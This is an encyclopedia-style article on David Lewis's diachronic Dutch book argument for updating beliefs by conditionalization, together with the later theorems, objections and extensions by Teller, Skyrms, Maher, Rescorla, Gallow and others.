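# David Lewis's "Why Conditionalize?" and the Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating

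## Lewis's 1972 argument for updating by conditional probability

Conditionalization is a rule for revising degrees of belief in light of evidence. Under this rule, someone who learns E and nothing more should believe any proposition P to the degree that she previously believed P on the supposition of E. Bayesians, the statisticians and philosophers who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, regard this as the normal way to learn. One of the main arguments that rationality requires it comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, in *Why conditionalize?* (1999), a short course handout he wrote in 1972. Lewis argued that a person who plans to respond to evidence in any other way can lose money to a bettor who knows no more than she does, with no chance of a compensating gain.

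Philosophers now call this the diachronic Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee she loses money. A diachronic Dutch book includes bets made at different times. Critics have long disputed what such losses show about rationality. Since 2009, some decision theorists have also asked whether an ideal agent should act on updated beliefs at all.

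### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. One way to measure a person's credence in P is to find the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if P is true and nothing otherwise. If she would buy or sell a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents, her credence in heads is 0.5.

Prices of this kind can together guarantee a loss even when none of them is foolish alone. Suppose a believer has credence 0.3 that one horse will win a race, 0.3 that a second horse will win, and 0.5 that one or the other will. A bettor sells her a ticket on each horse, for $0.60 in all, and buys from her a ticket on "one or the other" for $0.50. She must pay out on the third ticket whatever she collects on the first two, so she loses $0.10 whichever horse wins. Her credences violate the law that the probability of one or the other of two incompatible propositions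 is the sum of their probabilities. A bettor can construct a similar set of bets against someone who violates any other basic law of probability. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), credits the proof to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked separately in the 1920s and 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, and people have argued ever since about what he meant. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the laws of probability. Credences that obey these laws are called coherent.

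Write M for the believer's credences before any evidence arrives. Her conditional probability for P given E is a ratio:

M(P given E) = M(P and E) / M(E), provided M(E) is above zero.

This ratio is also the price she should pay for a conditional bet that pays $1 if P is true but lapses, with her money returned, if E is false. If she priced the bet differently, she would be open to an ordinary Dutch book, with every bet placed on the same day.

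All of that concerns a single moment. M(P given E) is built from two credences that she has today, and the laws of probability do not connect it with what she will believe tomorrow. Let M_E be the credences she would have after learning E. M and M_E can both be coherent even if M_E(P) differs from M(P given E). In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking concluded that betting arguments could not rule out such a difference, because no bettor could make a Dutch book against a person who replaced her old conditional probabilities with another coherent set.

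Hacking was right about the case he considered. Howson, in *Dutch book arguments and consistency*, grants that once the evidence is in, a believer can choose any new credences without exposing herself to a Dutch book. But if she has settled in advance how she will respond to each thing she might learn, a bettor can plan bets around her responses. Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, attributes Hacking's skepticism to his assessing a pair of credences, one for now and one for later, instead of the strategy connecting them.

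Hilary Putnam had already hinted at this in an essay printed in 1967. He wrote that with a certain learning rule a person's bets might be coherent at each time and yet "one's total betting strategy through time will not be coherent". He said this could be shown but gave no proof. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch dates the essay to 1963, when Putnam wrote it for the Voice of America, so he made the claim about nine years before Lewis wrote out an argument for it.

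### A handout for a course

In 1972, Lewis believed that the argument was already well known. He looked for it in print, failed to find it, and reconstructed it for his students. His own earlier teaching may help to explain why he thought it was well known. Lewis's *Philosophical Manuscripts*, a posthumous collection, includes notes for a 1969 graduate course at the University of California, Los Angeles, with one chapter on the "statics" of rational belief and another on its "kinematics". Bricker (2024), in a review of the collection, reports that the notes approach both subjects through Dutch book arguments. Lewis introduced the notes by remarking that almost nothing in them was new.

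Lewis showed the 1972 handout to Paul Teller, who put the argument into a journal article with Lewis's permission. In *Conditionalization and observation*, Teller (1973) credits Lewis, writing "The argument is entirely his", though the presentation and any defects of formulation were Teller's own. The article became the standard source, and philosophers knew Lewis's argument from it for a quarter of a century.

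Lewis published the original handout in 1999, lightly edited and with an introduction dated 1997. He did so because he thought that Teller's version had left some readers wondering why a believer should conditionalize on everything that experience has just taught her and nothing more, which the handout explained.

### The three-step plan

Lewis starts with a believer who has coherent credences M at time 0 and will have some course of experience between then and time 1. A list of propositions describes every possible course of experience in full detail, and exactly one proposition on the list is true. For each E on the list, she would end up with a definite set of credences M_E if E is true. She conditionalizes if, for every E on the list and every proposition P, M_E(P) equals M(P given E).

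Lewis adds two assumptions about betting. The believer's prices reveal her credences at both times, and she finds any sum or multiple of acceptable transactions acceptable too. With real money, people break the condition about sums for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveler with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. She might happily risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, since losing both would mean walking home. This problem does not arise in Lewis's argument because the dollars stand for whatever the believer values, in amounts that add up.

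Suppose that for some E on the list, M_E(P) is lower than x, where x is M(P given E). The bettor proceeds as follows.

1. At time 0 he sells her two tickets. One pays $1 if P and E are both true, the other pays $x if E is false.
2. He waits until time 1, when both of them find out whether E is true.
3. If E is true, he buys from her a ticket that pays $1 if P is true, at her new price, M_E(P).

The two tickets in step 1 are together equivalent to the conditional bet. If E is false, she gets $x back, and if E is true, she holds a $1 ticket on P. She values the first ticket at M(P and E), which is x times M(E), and the second at x times M(not E). Since M(E) and M(not E) sum to 1, the total is exactly $x, which is what the conditional bet should cost.

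Suppose M(E) is 0.5 and M(P and E) is 0.4, so M(P given E) is 0.8. On learning E, however, this believer would have a credence of only 0.6 in P. The first ticket costs her $0.40. The second, which pays $0.80 if E is false, also costs $0.40, so she has now spent $0.80.

| Believer's cash flow | E false | E true, P true | E true, P false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the two tickets | −$0.80 | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |
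| Collects on "P and E" | 0 | +$1.00 | 0 |
| Collects on "not E" | +$0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells a ticket on P at time 1 | no sale | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| Pays out on the ticket she sold | 0 | −$1.00 | 0 |
| Net | $0 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

If E is true, the ticket she bought and the ticket she sold cancel out, so whether P is true doesn't affect her payoff. She bought for $0.80 and sold for $0.60, so she loses $0.20. If M_E(P) were 0.9 instead, the bettor would reverse every trade, buying the package from her for $0.80 and selling her a ticket on P for $0.90 once E came true. She would then lose $0.10.

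This is not yet a Dutch book in the strict sense, because she breaks even when E is false. She risks a loss with no chance of gain, and Teller's version adds a third bet that makes the loss certain. But even the weaker result is awkward for her. She finds each trade acceptable when it is offered, yet her credences at time 0 give E an even chance of being true, so someone who used those credences and knew her plan would value the whole sequence at minus 10 cents.

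The bettor needs very little for this. At time 1, he and the believer must both know whether E is true. He must also know beforehand which way she will depart from the rule. Lewis credits this point to Gilbert Harman and to a Princeton student, D. Kaplan, and replies that a believer who cannot predict her own responses to evidence is irrational in a different way.

### Why the total evidence

A card draw illustrates the question that Teller's readers were left with. Someone draws one card from a full deck, and the believer will learn only its color, so her evidence list has two entries, red and black. Why can't the bettor apply his plan to a different list, such as the four suits, and show that she is irrational for failing to conditionalize on the suit?

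Let P be the proposition that the card is the ace of hearts, and let a ticket on P pay $26 if P is true. Given hearts, the probability of P is 1 in 13, so she will pay $2 for a bet on P that is refunded unless the card is a heart. Given only that the card is red, the probability is 1 in 26, so if she sees red and conditionalizes correctly, she will sell a ticket on P for $1. A bettor who sells her the conditional bet, and buys it back whenever the card is a heart, makes $1 each time. To do that, though, he must know that the card is a heart when she knows only that it is red. If he also knows only that it is red, and buys back whenever he sees red, he makes $1 on hearts and loses $1 on diamonds, where he has refunded the conditional bet and holds a worthless ticket. Hearts and diamonds are equally likely, so his expected profit is zero. Lewis's general point is that being exploitable by somebody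 with greater knowledge proves nothing "derogatory" about a person's rationality.

If the setup is changed so that she sees the suit, losing money at the same prices does show a fault in how she updates. Suppose she sees a heart but adjusts her credences only for the card's being red, so that her new credence in the ace of hearts is 1 in 26. Whenever the card is a heart, the bettor again sells at $2 and buys back at $1, but this time he uses only what she has seen herself. She loses a dollar because she ignored part of her evidence.

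A proposition may also be compatible with more than one possible piece of evidence. "The card is an ace" is compatible with both red and black. If the believer will see only the color, her later credences if the card is an ace depend on which color it is. Her credence in hearts, for example, would be 1/2 after a red ace and 0 after a black one. Step 3 of the plan requires a single later price, so the bettor has to deal with red aces and black aces separately. But "The card is a red ace" implies both that the card is red and that it is an ace, which she will not learn, so once again he can profit only by knowing more than she does.

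The handout thus derives the requirement of total evidence from the condition that the bettor never use information the believer lacks. He can fairly exploit her if she conditionalizes on less than she has learned, but he cannot fairly fault her for failing to conditionalize on more.

### What being exploitable shows

Lewis's argument is poor if read as advice about protecting one's money. Lewis himself says that there are not many "sneaky Dutchmen" about, and that anyone who sees one coming can decline to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further weakness of this prudential reading, from the work of Alan Hájek. Wherever a cunning bettor could guarantee an incoherent person a loss, a generous one could reverse the trades and guarantee her a gain. Here, a benefactor could buy the package from the believer at $0.80 and then, if E came true, sell her a ticket on P at $0.60.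 She would gain 20 cents half the time and lose nothing the other half. If the only objection to not conditionalizing were that it leaves her open to exploitation, the benefactor's trades would be an equally good argument for not conditionalizing.

Lewis locates the fault in the exploitable person's opinions. Such a person, he writes, has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". In the example, the transaction gives her a $1 ticket on P, for a price, if E is true, and leaves her as she was if E is false. She can arrange it now by buying the conditional bet, or she can wait and buy an ordinary ticket on P if E comes true. Either way, she pays and gets the same ticket only if E is true. Yet she would pay up to 80 cents one way and no more than 60 the other. The bettor just collects the difference, and the benefactor's gift would reveal the same two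 prices. Skyrms defends Ramsey's original argument similarly in *Coherence*, arguing that worries about whether one will ever meet a cunning bettor concern the "dramatic device" and do not affect the underlying logic.

This reading does not fit every violation of the probability laws. Someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard of the proof can be sold a losing bet on it, but it is hard to find two conflicting valuations in her head, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The reading fits Lewis's own case better, because the agent prices two routes to the same outcome differently. It still depends on her plan, because she will quote the 60-cent price only tomorrow, and that price contradicts today's only if she is already committed to it today.

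### Whom the rule is for

Lewis concludes the handout's main argument without qualification, writing that "you are rational only if you conditionalize". But in the introduction he added in 1997, he explains that his advice is for a severely idealized, superhuman subject who never mistakes the evidence and has no conceptual discoveries left to make.

The first of these idealizations lets Lewis reconcile his argument with Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Jeffrey thought people often have no sentence they are prepared to treat as certain and condition on. For example, a glimpse in bad light may raise a believer's credence in E without raising it to 1. Under Jeffrey's rule, she keeps her old conditional probabilities and averages them, weighted by her new credences in E and not-E. Suppose that in the running example M(P given not E) is 0.2. If the glimpse leaves her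 two-thirds confident of E, her new credence in P is two-thirds of 0.8 plus one-third of 0.2, or 0.6.

That is the credence for which the bettor charged her 20 cents. Whether it was a mistake depends on whether she could have misread the evidence. If E is true and she cannot be wrong about it, hedging against error can only hurt her, and she should have gone to 0.8. If she might have misread the evidence, 0.6 may be right, and Lewis's plan does not apply, since it assumes that she knows by time 1 whether E is true. Lewis concludes that he and Jeffrey do not disagree, because they are advising different people. He writes that a fallible person "has no business heeding counsels of perfection" that she cannot follow.

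His other idealization concerns new ideas. Suppose someone has divided her credence among three hypotheses, H1, H2 and H3, with a little left over for "none of the above". One day she notices that "none of the above" includes a hypothesis H4 that is far nicer than the other three. She has no new experience to conditionalize on, so strict conditionalizing would leave her credences unchanged, but Lewis thinks she would be wise to move some of her belief to H4.

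The ideal subject never revises his beliefs without new evidence. Lewis says this does not make him pig-headed, because he made every conceptual discovery "in his cradle" and gave H4 due weight from the start. Ordinary people did not, and Lewis thinks they would be unwise to wait for new evidence as the ideal subject does, because they lack the foresight that made his steadiness reasonable. In Lewis's view, some of their departures from ideal rationality are needed to make up for others.

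## Teller and Skyrms turn the argument into a theorem, 1973 to 1993

In Lewis's example the believer loses $0.20 if E is true and breaks even if it is false. Teller's 1973 article adds a bet that makes her lose either way. At time 0 the bettor also sells her a ticket that pays $0.20 if E is true. Her credence in E is 0.5, so she pays $0.10 for it. If E is false, the ticket is worthless and she is down $0.10. If E is true, the $0.20 payout covers her loss on the other trades, but she is still down the $0.10 she paid for the ticket. In general, her loss is the gap between M(P given E) and M_E(P), multiplied by M(E).

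She may have no reason to accept bets that she regards as exactly fair. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, answers this objection by having the bettor pay her a small premium on every trade. With a premium of one cent, every trade looks slightly favorable to her, but she still loses 6 cents overall if E is true, after four trades, and 7 cents if E is false, after three.

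Teller concluded only that the argument condemns an explicitly formulated plan for changing one's beliefs in some way other than conditionalization. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* mentions an extreme case of a person without a plan, who will pick her new credences at random when the evidence comes in. She is not vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book, though few people would consider her a model of rationality.

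The same article also gives Teller's own argument, which involves no betting. Its central assumption, which Maher identifies in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), is that if two propositions both imply E and the believer thought them equally likely, they should remain equally likely after she learns E and nothing else. Suppose she gives E a credence of 0.5, split equally among five possibilities, and P is true in four of them. Once she learns E, the five must remain equal and add up to 1, so each rises from 0.1 to 0.2. P then gets 0.8, which is M(P given E), as conditionalization requires. Readers who doubt that betting losses reveal anything about belief may prefer this argument, but its premise is already close to the conclusion.

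### The converse

Lewis and Teller had shown that every rival to conditionalization is exploitable. In 1987 Skyrms showed that conditionalization itself is not exploitable, which neither of them had done.

Skyrms gives the exact definition of coherence over time that such a proof requires. The believer announces her prices for today and her updating rule, which together form her "epistemic strategy". She will then make one of a finite number of observations, to each of which she assigns positive probability. A bettor's strategy consists of a finite set of trades for today and a further finite set for each observation the believer might make. The believer's strategy is coherent if no bettor's strategy would leave her with a loss in every possible case.

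The proof that a conditionalizer is coherent rests on the equivalence Lewis used to construct his Dutch book. Suppose the believer will conditionalize, so she will trade tickets on P at $0.80 if she learns E. A bettor who plans to buy one from her then could get the same result by buying Lewis's two-ticket package from her today, also for $0.80. He can replace every later trade with trades today in the same way. So if he could construct a Dutch book over time, he could also construct one today, which is impossible against someone whose credences obey the laws of probability.

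Without this result the argument would prove little, because if a bettor could exploit people whatever rule they followed, being exploitable would be no sign of a bad rule. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* describes a case of this kind from the philosopher Vann McGee, in which a person who believes that a coin is fair faces an endless series of bets on when it will first land tails. In the first bet she loses £1 if the first toss lands heads and wins £3 if it lands tails. In the second she loses £4 if the first toss lands tails, wins £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss, and otherwise neither wins nor loses. The later bets continue the pattern with growing stakes. She expects to gain £1 on each bet, yet if she takes them all she ends up £1 poorer however the coin lands. Her opinion of the coin is sensible, so the loss can't be evidence against it. The example requires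 infinitely many bets with no upper limit on the stakes, whereas Skyrms's definition allows only finitely many bets.

Together, the theorem and its converse show that conditionalization is the only updating rule that avoids a diachronic Dutch book in Lewis's setting. This is still a mathematical result about prices and payoffs. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla separates Dutch book theorems, which can be proved, from Dutch book arguments, which use the theorems to defend a claim about how one ought to believe. He reports that philosophers have grown more skeptical of the arguments over the past few decades, though the theorems still hold.

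### Seeing the loss coming

Isaac Levi raised a difficulty in 1987, and Maher developed it in 1992. The believer knows her own updating rule. If she also knows the bettor's plan, she can work out today that buying his three tickets will lose her $0.10 whatever happens. Refusing to trade with him seems to cost her nothing, so she refuses, and he can't carry out the Dutch book.

Maher compares the situation to a tax. Someone whose credence in rain is 1/2 would normally accept a bet at even odds. But if she must pay tax on winnings and cannot deduct losses, she can refuse the bet without changing her mind about the weather, because the odds after tax are no longer even. A trade she foresees making tomorrow at a bad price works like the tax. If she isn't sure that the second offer will come, Maher says, she may accept the first bets for the sake of a likely gain. She is then running a risk, but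 that isn't irrational. He adds that a neighbor could shoot him when he walks past the house, but it does not follow that he should stay indoors.

Maher's main target was a similar argument for Reflection, the principle that one should defer now to the credences one expects to have later, but he judged Lewis's argument "fallacious for the same reason". His objection weakens Lewis's own reading of the argument less than it weakens the theorem's betting scenario. A believer who foresees the loss and refuses the first bets avoids losing money, but she still values a bet on P, conditional on E, at 80 cents by one route and 60 by the other.

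Skyrms replied that it would not do even that. He first pointed out that the theorem contains no formal mistake, since it assumes that the believer posts her prices and honors them, and that the bettor need not tell her his plan. He then granted, for the sake of argument, the rules Maher wanted, under which the bettor must disclose his whole strategy in advance and the believer may refuse to trade today after thinking through everything that would follow.

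Maher had assumed that if she refuses, the bettor makes no further offers. But as Skyrms puts it, "Deciding now not to bet ever is not an option." The bettor's plan includes an offer to buy a ticket on P from her for $0.60 if E turns out to be true, and he can make that offer whether or not she traded with him before. She will accept it, because by then her credence in P will be 0.6 and the price will look fair to her.

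If she refuses and E and P are both true, she receives $0.60 for the ticket and pays out $1, a loss of $0.40. If E is true and P is false, she keeps the $0.60. Today she thinks P is 80 percent likely given E, so she values her position after E at 0.8 × (−$0.40) + 0.2 × $0.60 = −$0.20. The chance of E is one half, so refusing has an expected cost of $0.10.

| Her choice today | E false | E true, P true | E true, P false | Expected value today |
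|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the three tickets | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Refuse them | $0 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |

Foreseeing the bettor's plan does not make her better off by her own estimate. If he pays his one-cent premiums, refusing to buy today leaves her worse off, because buying would earn her three extra cents. She knows she will make a bad sale tomorrow, and today's tickets in effect insure her against it, so she does best to buy them.

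All of this depends on the bettor staying around, and Levi had asked whether a rational bettor would. In game theory, a threat is credible only if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Skyrms supposes that the bettor starts with the same credences as the believer and updates by conditionalization. Once E is known, he values a ticket on P at $0.80 and can buy one from the believer for $0.60. He expects to make $0.20 whatever happened the day before, so he stays. Skyrms then treats the believer's choice of an updating rule as the first move of a game between the two. If she conditionalizes, their prices always agree and neither can expect to profit from the other. With any other rule, he expects to gain from betting and she expects to lose.

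That reply answers the objection as Maher stated it, but it assumes that the bettor is persistent, which the original story did not mention. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, finds that the corresponding Dutch book against people who violate Reflection also works on a foresighted victim only if the bettor is persistent, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that exploitability always proves irrationality. The reply also assumes that the believer will act tomorrow on tomorrow's credences. Someone who could resolve today to reject the later offer, and kept to it, would lose nothing.

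Skyrms did not think the theorem settled how people should live. He agreed with Maher that rationality does not require coherence whatever the drawbacks, and discussed the case of Ulysses, who expects that hearing the Sirens will make him certain that it is safe to sail toward them. Ulysses could make this change conform to conditionalization by becoming certain now that sailing will be safe if he hears the song. That would be a mad thing to believe, and Skyrms observes that it would also be an odd way to become coherent, because the change from his present beliefs to the doctored ones would need its own justification. Where coherence has drawbacks, one has to weigh them against the benefits. Skyrms wrote in 1993 that he, Maher and Levi were now in substantial agreement. If so, Levi later moved away from it. According to Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*,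 Levi held by 2002 that betting arguments have force only when all the bets are made at one time.

### Uncertain evidence

Lewis's theorem covers a believer who becomes certain of something. Armendt's *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980) extended it to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. The rule leaves a believer's credences conditional on E unchanged. Someone who breaks it will price a bet on P conditional on E differently tomorrow than she does today. If tomorrow's price is always lower, the bettor sells her the conditional bet today, buys it back tomorrow, and adds a side bet on E to make the profit certain.

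The harder case is a believer whose conditional price will sometimes rise and sometimes fall, depending on how confident of E she becomes. The bettor now has to make today's bets conditional on her ending up in the range where the price falls. For this to work, Armendt has to assume that, given that E is true, how strongly the believer will come to believe E gives her no further evidence about P. This is usually harmless. For example, let E be that a coin is fair and P that its tenth toss lands heads. If the coin is fair, the chance of heads is one half, even if the first nine tosses have made her doubt its fairness. The assumption fails if P is about her own state of mind or something correlated with it, and Armendt finds that in such cases the believer can depart from Jeffrey's rule without exposing herself to a Dutch book.

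Skyrms found a way to do without bets on the believer's future opinions. Suppose a believer is unsure of a jellybean's color and flavor. She first sees it in dim light, which shifts her credences about its color, and then someone announces the true color. At the start, she thinks a red bean is 80 percent likely to be cherry. If she learned only about color from the glimpse, then her final credence in cherry, once she hears that the bean is red, should be 0.8 however the glimpse shifted her credences about color. Lewis's theorem applies to the step from the glimpse to the announcement, because she then learns the color for certain. It requires that her credence in cherry given red was also 0.8 after the glimpse. So the glimpse must have left that conditional credence unchanged, as Jeffrey's rule requires. Skyrms also proved a converse for this setting.

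Gallow notes that the theorem covers only how a believer should respond to an observation in dim light when an announcement will follow. Most uncertain observations are never followed by such an announcement, so the argument needs a further premise to show that the same response is right in those cases.

### Evidence of probability zero, and false evidence

Lewis's ratio for conditional probability is undefined when M(E) is zero, which excludes a good deal of ordinary science. If a star's mass could be any number in some range, standard probability theory gives nearly every exact value a probability of zero, but astronomers still want to say what they should believe if they find that the mass has one of those values.

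Rescorla proves a Dutch book theorem and a converse for such cases, using Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 theory of conditional probability. Kolmogorov assigns conditional probabilities for all the possible readings together, rather than defining the probability of P given each reading separately. Their total over any set of readings, weighted by how probable the readings are, must equal the prior probability that P is true and the reading falls in that set. Rescorla shows that updating by these probabilities is the only policy that avoids a Dutch book. The proof assumes that the addition law for probabilities holds for infinite as well as finite lists of alternatives, which de Finetti and others disputed.

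A second restriction in Lewis's theorem is that whatever the believer learns is true. If she becomes certain of E by mistake, the bettor's plan can fail. In the running example, she gets back the $0.80 she paid for the conditional bet, because E is false, and she sells a ticket on P for $0.60. If P is also false, she keeps the $0.60. Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, proves a version that also covers mistaken certainty, and Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, derives it as a special case of a more general Dutch book argument. In *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla removes both restrictions. These results bear on the scope of Lewis's conclusion, which he had limited to a superhuman subject who never mistakes the evidence.

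### When possible pieces of evidence overlap

This treatment does not work for Lewis's assumption that the propositions the believer might learn are mutually exclusive. Gallow shows that without this assumption, a bettor can make a Dutch book against someone *because* she conditionalizes.

In Gallow's example, a psychologist has put an object in a room. It is a green sphere, a green cube or a blue sphere, and the believer gives each possibility a credence of 1/3. A friend who has been in the room tells her, truthfully, that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical. If she learns that it is green, she rules out the blue sphere, and conditionalizing raises her credence in the green sphere to 1/2. If she learns that it is spherical, she rules out the green cube, and her credence in the green sphere also rises to 1/2. Before she learns either, the bettor buys from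 her, for $2, a ticket that pays $6 if the object is a green sphere. Afterwards he sells it back to her for $3. She loses a dollar in every case, and he doesn't need to know which of the two things she learned.

Suppose the friend had said instead that she would learn the object's color. Green and blue exclude each other, so Lewis's theorem applies, and on learning "green" she must raise her credence in the green sphere to 1/2 to avoid a Dutch book. Her prior credences and evidence are the same in both versions, but avoiding a Dutch book requires different responses. Conditionalization as philosophers usually state it depends only on prior credences and the evidence received, not on what else one might have learned. Gallow concludes that nobody can consistently accept this unrestricted rule and also hold that rational people are never open to diachronic Dutch books.

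Lewis can avoid this problem because his list describes each possible course of experience in full detail. "I learned that it is green" and "I learned that it is spherical" are mutually exclusive, even though "it is green" and "it is spherical" are not. Suppose that if the object is a green sphere, she is equally likely to learn either fact. Then the probability that the object is a green cube and she learns "green" is 1/3, and the probability that it is a green sphere and she learns "green" is 1/6. If she conditionalizes on having learned "green", her credence in the green sphere stays at 1/3, and the bettor makes nothing.

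This works for a believer who can always tell exactly what she has learned. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that people with inexact perception sometimes cannot, and Gallow's problem remains for them.

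## Objections to binding a believer over time, 1984 to 2026

Lewis's bets also support a principle that most philosophers reject. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used them to argue for Reflection, the principle that a believer should defer to her future credences. Her credence in P today, given that her credence in P tomorrow will be r, should be r. Suppose a believer thinks there is an even chance of E, the proposition that her credence in P will be 0.6 tomorrow, but her credence in P today, given E, is 0.8. If the bettor follows Lewis's plan, his three tickets and later purchase cost her $0.10 whatever happens, just as they did when E was a piece of evidence.

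Maher replies with the case of a sober woman who is sure that after ten drinks she could not drive safely but would feel certain that she could. Reflection requires her to be certain now that if she comes to feel certain tonight that she can drive safely, she will be able to. If she knows that she will have the ten drinks, perhaps against her will, Reflection requires her to be certain while still sober that she will be able to drive safely afterwards.

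She can still lose money by ignoring this advice. Suppose she thinks she has an even chance of having the ten drinks. A bettor offers her one bet now and another if she gets drunk.

| Payoff to her | Does not drink | Drinks and could drive safely | Drinks and could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet offered while she is sober | −$1 | −$2 | +$2 |
| Bet offered once she is drunk | no bet | +$1 | −$3 |
| Net | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

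While sober, a woman expects to gain 50 cents from one bet, and when drunk, she expects to gain a dollar from another. Together the bets cost her a dollar whatever happens, yet she is surely right to distrust what she will think when drunk.

Maher also shows that Reflection can make it rational to take a mind-altering drug. Someone offers bets on a fair coin that pay $1 for a correct call and cost $2 for a wrong one, so a sensible person declines. A harmless drug would make her certain of heads or certain of tails, and she has no idea which. If she obeys Reflection, she must now believe that whatever the drug makes her certain of will be true, so she should take it and expect to win $1. But the drug only makes her call the toss at random, so she should expect to lose 50 cents.

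Van Fraassen defended Reflection by comparing a credence to a commitment. A person who said "even if I promise to marry you, I might not do it" would undermine her own integrity, and he thought a person who disowned her future credences would do the same. Maher answered that the drinker isn't predicting she will break a commitment. She is more like someone who says it would be foolish to promise to marry this man, which is an honorable thing to say.

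### Which betting arguments to trust

If van Fraassen's argument fails, Lewis's may fail too, since the bets are the same. David Christensen argued in 1991 that both fail. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) explains his view: a Dutch book reveals an inconsistency, but an inconsistency between beliefs held at different times is harmless, like changing one's mind or disagreeing with someone else. If one person prices a ticket on P at 80 cents and another prices it at 60, a bettor can profit by buying from the second and selling to the first, but neither person need be irrational.

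Skyrms attributes Christensen's skepticism, like Hacking's, to looking at a pair of credences instead of the strategy connecting them. Briggs adds that a person's earlier and later selves ought to cohere better than two strangers do, because otherwise she could neither plan nor draw conclusions from what she learns. She may change her mind, but she should not adopt a policy for doing so that makes no sense to her now.

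Briggs therefore keeps Lewis's argument and looks for a different fault in van Fraassen's. On Briggs's view, some Dutch books reveal incoherence, while others reveal only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not has beliefs that can't all be true, but someone who only suspects herself of holding both beliefs may be right, and may have good evidence for her suspicion.

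Briggs's "suppositional test" holds the bets fixed and varies the facts. A set of bets reveals incoherence only if it would lose money in every possible situation, including those in which the believer would have had different credences and made different bets.

Lewis's bets meet this standard, because the three tickets and the later sale lose $0.10 whether E is true or false. In van Fraassen's version, if her credence tomorrow is not 0.6, she buys the three tickets for $0.90, makes no later sale, and loses $0.10. With no bet added, the same tickets would have paid $1.20 if her credence had been 0.6 and P had been true, a gain of $0.30. She would actually have lost money in that situation, but only because her different credence would have led her to make a further bet.

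On this account the drinker's distrust of her later opinion is self-doubt, and there is nothing wrong with it. Briggs keeps Reflection only for a believer who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. For such a believer, it follows from the ordinary laws of probability, without any appeal to bets made over time. Anyone else should allow for the error she expects. Suppose a magician is 90 percent likely to know how a fair coin landed, and is eloquent enough to convince his listener whether he knows or not. Conditional on his convincing her that it landed heads, Reflection requires her credence in heads today to be 1. Briggs's corrected rule gives 0.95, the sum of the 0.9 chance that he knows and the 0.05 chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly.

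Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the suppositional test for coherence is too strict and wrongly counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherent. Without the test, she sees no justification for accepting Lewis's argument while rejecting van Fraassen's, so she concludes that philosophers should reject all diachronic Dutch book arguments. That conclusion follows only if no other test will work, and Mahtani later proposed another one.

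In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Michael Rescorla describes Mahtani's 2015 suggestion that a genuine Dutch book must produce a loss however one reinterprets the words in the bets, apart from logical words such as "and" and "not". Van Fraassen's bets fail this test. If "her credence will be 0.6" meant that her credence would be some other number, the bettor's purchase tomorrow would no longer match the tickets he sold today. Rescorla agrees that van Fraassen's argument fails but rejects this explanation, because people bet on what a sentence means, and a bet on a reinterpreted sentence is a different bet.

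His own explanation is that the bets guarantee a loss only if van Fraassen's bettor can detect the believer's credences infallibly. The bettor must make his purchase tomorrow if and only if her credence in P is 0.6. If he misjudges her credence and fails to make the offer, she keeps her three tickets and is $0.30 better off if P is true.

Van Fraassen could reply that the believer will know her own credences tomorrow, and that the bettor may fairly know whatever she knows. Rescorla denies that she must know them. A defense attorney who thinks his client is guilty may convince himself that he doesn't think so, and hardly anyone can tell a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.6001. Lewis's bets don't require this knowledge, because his bettor waits to learn E, which is usually a fact about a card or a coin. Rescorla concludes that the argument for conditionalization does not extend to Reflection,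 but leaves open whether the original argument succeeds.

Rescorla's explanation seems the more secure of the two, because it depends only on what the bettor has to know and needs no general theory of which losses show incoherence. It removes one reason to distrust Lewis's argument but doesn't give a new reason to accept it.

### A believer without a settled rule

Lewis's bettor has to know today how the believer will respond if she learns E tomorrow. Suppose he knows only that learning E will move her credence in P to either 0.6 or 0.9. He sells her the conditional bet on P for $0.80. If she goes to 0.6, he buys it back and makes $0.20. If she goes to 0.9, he can buy it back at a loss of $0.10, or leave the bet open and lose $0.20 if P turns out to be true. If he instead buys the conditional bet from her at the start, he can profit if she goes to 0.9 but may lose money if she goes to 0.6.

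Kaplan and Harman objected that if the believer cannot predict her own response to new evidence, the bettor can exploit her only by knowing more than she does. Lewis granted the point but replied that such unpredictability is irrational in a different way.

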